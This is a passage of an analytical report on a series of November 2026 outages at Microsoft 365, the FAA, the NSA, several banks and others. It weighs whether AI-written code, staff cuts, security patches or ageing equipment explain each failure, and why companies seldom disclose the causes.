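Managers could have paid for work on any of these weaknesses before November. Some of that work is expensive, though, and an engineer might reasonably have judged that a failure of more than 80 per cent of the gateways was too unlikely to plan for. Microsoft would look more negligent if somebody had warned about the weaknesses and the company had turned down the work, but there is no public evidence of such a warning.

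The subheading of *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) calls the bug "previously-encountered". If engineers had met the defect before November and left it in place, that would be clear neglect. But Microsoft reported no impact in the months after the fix went out, so the phrase is probably a loose way of saying the bug was old.

Microsoft has since treated these weaknesses as serious. Satya Nadella opened the company's Ignite conference on 17 November with an apology, according to Kelly (2026) in *Satya Nadella issues apology to customers in wake of Microsoft 365 outage*. Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* that the company also declared an internal "Code Red". 365Fanatic notes that the improvements in the final report run into 2027 and that some have no date yet. Work on that scale suggests that the underlying problems were larger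 than one bad fix, though a company under this much criticism would also want to promise a lot.

The replacement explanation is right only if AI also caused the neglect. On Ian Betteridge's argument, it could have, because Microsoft was spending heavily on AI data centres and had reason to save money elsewhere. But neither report mentions a budget, and nobody has shown that Microsoft cut spending on the gateways or their tests after it took up AI.

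The problem may be older than AI coding tools. In March 2026, eight months before the outage, a former Microsoft engineer published an essay saying that quality at Azure, the company's cloud business, began to decline before those tools were in use. The engineer could not have been reacting to the outage, but may have judged a former employer harshly. The essay is also about Azure, not the gateways that failed. If the same decline affected Microsoft 365, AI could have prolonged or worsened the neglect but did not start it. Records showing when the test machines stopped matching the live ones would help date the problem.

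### Was it a hurried security patch?

The patching explanation holds only if the July fix closed a security flaw that AI had found, and only if Microsoft skipped checks that would have caught the defect. Neither has been established, and two details count against the explanation.

One is that Microsoft made the fix only for its gateways. A security flaw in Windows would normally affect many other customers, who would also need the fix. A change for one group of servers looks more like an attempt to improve their speed or reliability. The change could still have been a security fix if the flaw was in something only the gateways used, and the final report describes a configuration specific to Exchange Online.

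The fix also passed a load test before Microsoft installed it, and there is no sign that anyone shortened the test. The test's known weaknesses were the machines it ran on and the traffic it used, so running it for longer might not have revealed anything new. Haste would matter only if Microsoft had better machines available and skipped them to save time.

The surge in Microsoft's security fixes in October and November does little to explain the outage, because the faulty change was already in place. The relevant question is how much pressure the gateway engineers were under before July.

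Security patches may have contributed in another way. Microsoft releases its regular Windows patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which in November was the 10th, two days before the outage. The planned maintenance that reduced the gateways' capacity could have been to install those patches, since servers usually have to stop taking traffic while they restart. If so, fixing flaws found by AI might have helped expose an unrelated defect. This is only a guess from the dates, and companies take servers out of use for many other reasons. The maintenance records for 10 to 12 November would show what Microsoft was doing to those servers and whether it had brought the work forward.

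## The FAA, the NSA, banks, Workday and others

The FAA's ground stop is the best documented of the remaining outages, mainly because Congress held hearings on it. The official account changed several times in three weeks but always involved network equipment. Neither the FAA nor the Transportation Department has blamed AI-written code or a security patch. The other organisations have explained much less, several of them in only a phrase or two.

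### How one router stopped flights nationwide

Air traffic controllers talk to pilots by radio and follow aircraft by radar, but the radios and radar dishes can be hundreds of miles from the controllers. A telecommunications network carries the signals between them. L3Harris, a defence and technology contractor, has run that network for the FAA since 2002, according to TechSpot's *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (2026).

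On 13 November an L3Harris technician installed a new router, a device that directs traffic across a network, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Soon after starting up, the router began sending out thousands of connection attempts. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports the FAA's figure of about 1,000 every four to five seconds.

That is 200 to 250 a second, which most modern equipment could handle. But the FAA later switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, which suggests that the messages were broadcasts, sent to every device on a network instead of to one address.

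Suppose an old router can handle 300 messages a second and receives 150 on an ordinary day. Another 225 takes the total to 375, so the router drops one message in five. If it gives every message the same priority, some of the lost messages carry radar data or a pilot's voice. Had the new router sent its messages to a single address, only the machines along that route would have had the extra load. A broadcast gives it to all of them at once. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 225.)

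L3Harris had changed only one site that afternoon, but a gradual release gives little protection when one machine can send traffic to all the others.

Controllers at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centres, which direct high-altitude traffic, reported intermittent radar and radio signals. Switching from a failed radio to a spare rarely takes more than 60 seconds, but this time the trouble also affected the backup lines, apparently because they shared the flooded network with the primary ones.

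L3Harris ended the flood by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, 4 hours 45 minutes after the instability began, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The FAA said that some of the day's 12,462 cancellations were unrelated to the ground stop.

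### The router and the fibre-optic line

In its first statement, the FAA mentioned only communication problems at several en-route centres. The next day Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that L3Harris had been updating old technology at a remote site, as Berger and Rose reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that Duffy blamed a faulty router, though investigators had not yet ruled out a mistake by the installer. Later reports attributed the ground stop to newly installed fibre-optic cable. Hanna and Muldowney repeat this explanation and link to a New York Times article of 18 November.

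The router and the cable were parts of the same job. L3Harris was replacing copper wires with fibre-optic lines, and the new router, made by Juniper, lets the older parts of the network communicate with the newer ones. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the ground stop resulted from a bad installation combined with a flaw in the fibre line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) and Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026) give the details:

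1. The main fibre line at El Dorado had a defect that the technician did not know about.
2. Because of the defect, the new router "couldn't configure itself properly".
3. The technician "ultimately forced it through".
4. The router then flooded the network over a backup copper line.

Bedford called this a preliminary finding. He also said the failure had revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design.

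A technician had first tried to install the equipment at El Dorado more than three weeks earlier, on 21 October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). If the bad line caused problems that day too, L3Harris had 23 days to find it.

The companies involved give a different account. Hours before Bedford testified, L3Harris blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router (KSL, *FAA leader to face Congress*). It also said that the recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse (WILM, *FAA Ground Stop Blamed On Router Incompatibility*, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, believes that its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". That agrees with King's early report of a misconfiguration (*Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026).

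These accounts could both be true, because a setting that is harmless with one type of router may set off a flood with another. L3Harris and its suppliers would share the blame for an incompatibility, but L3Harris would bear most of the blame for a wrong setting.

L3Harris said it had asked the maker of the malfunctioning routers to change their software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request. Both statements could be true if L3Harris meant the older routers, which the flood overwhelmed and which another company may have made.

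Officials said that L3Harris had installed the same Juniper devices at least 68 times before without trouble. This is weaker evidence of a safe procedure than it sounds, because even if each installation had a 1 in 30 chance of setting off a flood, all 68 would go well 10 per cent of the time. An installation can also go wrong later. The Amarillo site had received its router a few weeks before the outage, and that router malfunctioned too.

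Duffy criticized the contractor more harshly than Bedford had. On 2 December he told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and had not monitored the network adequately, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). His department then asked its Inspector General to investigate the company's testing before installation, its quality control, and its response to the failure. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed over its test logs.

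That investigation could show whether L3Harris had ever tested the new router alongside the older ones with a broken primary line. If it hadn't, the case would resemble Microsoft's, where load tests missed a defect because they ran on weaker machines than those in service.

### Whether the FAA lacked experienced people

The idea that the outage happened because experienced staff had left does not fit the technician who did the installation. Officials described the technician as an experienced Air Force veteran who had done the same work on the FAA's network many times. Experience may even have increased the risk, since someone whose earlier installations all went well is more tempted to force a difficult one through.

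The FAA may have had too few people who could check the contractor's work. Duffy admitted that its oversight was "not to the level we should have", and said people with the right technical skills were hard to get. Senator Tammy Duckworth, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that the department should supervise its contractors "every step of the way". An FAA engineer who knew both types of router might have asked, before the second attempt, what went wrong with the first.

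If Duffy is right, a shortage of expertise contributed to the outage. But he said specialists were hard to find and did not say that AI had replaced any. The shortage would support the replacement explanation only if the FAA had let specialists go, or stopped hiring them, because of AI, and there is no public sign that it did.

The economist Paul Krugman argued that underinvestment and job cuts under the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce, had contributed to the outage. EconoTimes found nothing in official documents to establish this. Even if Krugman is right, the outage would be evidence that experienced staff matter, but not that AI displaced them, because the cuts were mainly meant to reduce the size of government.

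The staffing figures in EconoTimes' article count controllers, who use the network but do not repair it. The FAA had 13,164 controllers at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, about 6 per cent fewer than in 2015, while flights increased by about 10 per cent between 2015 and 2024. A shortage of controllers could make a failure harder to manage but could not have caused the flood. It would be more useful to know how many FAA engineers are qualified to approve changes to the network, and how that number has changed since 2022.

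### Old equipment

The explanation that blames neglect has more support. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. The FAA made that assessment in 2023, after its system for sending notices to pilots failed. A system could be rated unsustainable because spare parts were scarce, there was too little money to maintain it, or it no longer did its job well enough.

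The total is good evidence of general neglect, though it does not measure how sound the telecommunications network was. It is also evidence that the neglect is old, because equipment does not wear out in the few months between the release of ChatGPT and an assessment in 2023. In September 2026 the GAO added that the FAA's previous modernisation programme, NextGen, had made limited progress over 20 years. Steven Jackson, a professor of information science at Cornell University, blames American disputes over taxes and public spending for this kind of neglect. AI spending by technology companies did not take money from the FAA's budget.

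Officials also had a reason to emphasise the age of the equipment. After the ground stop, Duffy nearly doubled his request for money to modernise air traffic control, to $50 billion. President Trump said that if there was a "silver lining", it was that Congress now seemed more willing to pay. The FAA stopped installing new Juniper routers, according to Associated Press' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026). The new router started the flood and the older equipment could not handle it. Replacing old machines faster would therefore not necessarily have prevented the outage, and might have meant more installations like the one at El Dorado.

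### AI and patches at the FAA

The technology site Futurism connected the ground stop with a recent rollout of AI at the FAA, in an article that Tangermann links to. The reported testimony and the companies' statements don't support a connection. They all describe a flood that began at a newly installed router. AI could have caused it only by choosing the router's settings, writing its software or telling the technician to go ahead. The Inspector General could check all three, but nobody involved has suggested any of them.

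Large organisations were introducing AI almost continuously in 2026, so nearly any failure that year would have followed a rollout of some kind. The timing is therefore weak evidence that AI caused a failure, though it is understandable that people suspected a link when an agency's systems failed soon after it introduced AI.

The patching explanation doesn't fit the FAA outage any better. L3Harris was replacing copper wires, and the company says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites over the years. Neither L3Harris nor the FAA has said the work was meant to fix a security flaw.

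The FAA may also have been hurrying because it aims to finish the first phase of its modernisation by December 2028. In September 2026, two months before the ground stop, the GAO warned that the agency had not combined 11,389 project schedules into a master schedule, and that this could disrupt air traffic operations. The warning was about planning in general and is not evidence that anyone rushed the work at El Dorado.

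### What the other organisations have disclosed

| Organisation | Cause given, and by whom | Evidence of AI-written code, lost staff or a patch |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Bad installation of a router on a faulty fibre line (FAA); incompatible routers (L3Harris) | Too few specialists to oversee the work, according to Duffy; no sign of AI-written code or a security patch |
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance (NSA); patches for PHP (Clayton) | Patches for flaws that AI had helped find |
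| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug (the bank) | Unnamed sources blame patches; author of the faulty code not disclosed |
| Bank of America, Wells Fargo | Unclear; some delays may have come from Chase | Unnamed sources blame patches |
| Capital One | Unclear | None known |
| Apple | A faulty internal update (Apple) | Purpose and author of the update not disclosed |
| United | A technical fault (United); details not disclosed | None known |
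| Amtrak | A network outage (Amtrak) | None known |
| Workday | No public report | Job cuts in 2025, with no known link to the outage |

Kitson (2026) wrote in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* that almost all the outages came from routine maintenance or software bugs. Those categories are too broad to reveal much about the underlying causes. Routine maintenance includes installing security patches, and either a person or a language model can write a bug.

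**The NSA's** reported link to PHP offers an unusual chance to test the faulty-code version, because PHP is open source and anyone can read its code and see who submitted each change. Researchers could check the October fixes for errors and ask the people who submitted them whether they used AI. They could not examine the NSA's own programs, though, and one of those may have been what failed to restart.

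**The banks** may have had fewer separate failures than the table suggests, since the bug at Chase could have delayed transfers elsewhere. Hanna and Muldowney list Capital One among the banks with outages that week but do not give a cause. Chase's explanation makes a broken cable or a power failure unlikely, but the bug could have been in last week's security patch or in a program from the 1990s. The date of the faulty code would be the most useful fact Chase could release.

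**Apple's** explanation is slightly more informative, because an update is a recent change that somebody should have reviewed and tested. The update may have contained code that nobody read, but it is just as possible that reviewers read it closely and missed the error, or that it failed only under the load of real customers.

**United's** interruption was too short for veteran engineers to have saved much time, even if it lasted 90 minutes rather than the 30 Deutscher gives. They might still have prevented the failure.

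**Amtrak's** outage could be indirectly linked to the FAA's. If stranded air passengers overloaded the booking system, the router in El Dorado helped cause both outages, and Amtrak's can be explained without AI-written code or the loss of experienced engineers. Amtrak called the problem a network outage, which could mean an overload or an unrelated fault. A record of how many people were using the site just before it failed would help show which it was.

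**Workday** is the only company in this group with a public connection between AI and job losses. In February 2025 it announced that it would cut about 1,750 jobs, 8.5 per cent of its staff, and put more money into AI. Those employees had been gone for well over a year when the outage happened. Losing them could have contributed to it if they included engineers who understood the system that failed, but the announcement does not show that they did. Many companies made similar cuts and had no outage that week.

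Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Agence France-Presse that companies are cutting the workers who maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI. (Kitson's article reproduces the AFP report.) Lyytinen thinks that repairing a large system requires deep knowledge of how its parts fit together, that AI-written code does not take this into account, and that fewer people now understand what the code does. This argument is close to Allen's, and Lyytinen has no obvious product to sell. But Lyytinen did not name an outage in which this had happened, and the payroll data show that employment of older software developers has grown.

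Jackson's explanation for failures during maintenance is different: systems now run "at full tilt" all the time, which leaves few quiet periods for planned upgrades. An airline with no night flights can shut down its network for a few hours while engineers replace a router, but one that flies around the clock has to keep the network running. This pressure existed before AI coding tools, and it makes every change riskier, whether a security patch or a new cable.

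### Why companies rarely publish causes

A company has little to gain from explaining an outage to the public. Customers who lost money may want compensation, and a written admission of a mistake would help their lawyers. Technical details can also help attackers, especially if the weakness hasn't been fixed. Some companies also have AI spending and layoffs to defend, as Hanna and Muldowney argued.

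Companies that publish detailed outage reports usually sell to customers who demand them. AWS and Microsoft run systems for other companies, whose engineers want to know whether the same failure could happen again. People who use Apple Pay in shops mostly want it to work again.

L3Harris's experience shows how disclosure can go badly for a company. It released its account on 30 November, the night before FAA head Bedford testified. Within two days Bedford had blamed a bad installation, Duffy had blamed a wrong configuration, and the Transportation Department had asked for an investigation into possible misrepresentations by the company. A private firm facing no congressional hearing would have less reason to take that risk.

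Regulators may learn more than the public does. A rule adopted in 2021 requires US banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer failure, even if nobody attacked them. But the notice is confidential and doesn't have to include a full explanation. Outsiders can get information from Amtrak more easily, because the Freedom of Information Act covers it in any year when it receives a federal subsidy. A journalist could request its records of the booking failure without waiting for a public report.

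Most companies do not explain their outages, whatever the cause, so a company's silence is very weak evidence about what went wrong. For example, if there is a 20 per cent chance that AI-written code caused a particular outage, and companies explain one outage in ten regardless of the cause, the chance is still 20 per cent when the company stays silent.

Embarrassment would change this only a little. Suppose companies publish the cause 5 per cent of the time when AI-written code is to blame and 15 per cent of the time otherwise. The chance that AI-written code caused a silent company's outage then rises slightly, to about 22 per cent.

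Silence might even be evidence against the patching explanation, since a hurried security patch is less embarrassing than an ordinary mistake and companies would have less reason to hide it. If companies published the cause 30 per cent of the time after a hurried security patch and 15 per cent of the time otherwise, silence would lower a 20 per cent chance of a hurried patch to about 17 per cent. These rates are guesses, but silence would be strong evidence only if companies nearly always published some causes and hid others.
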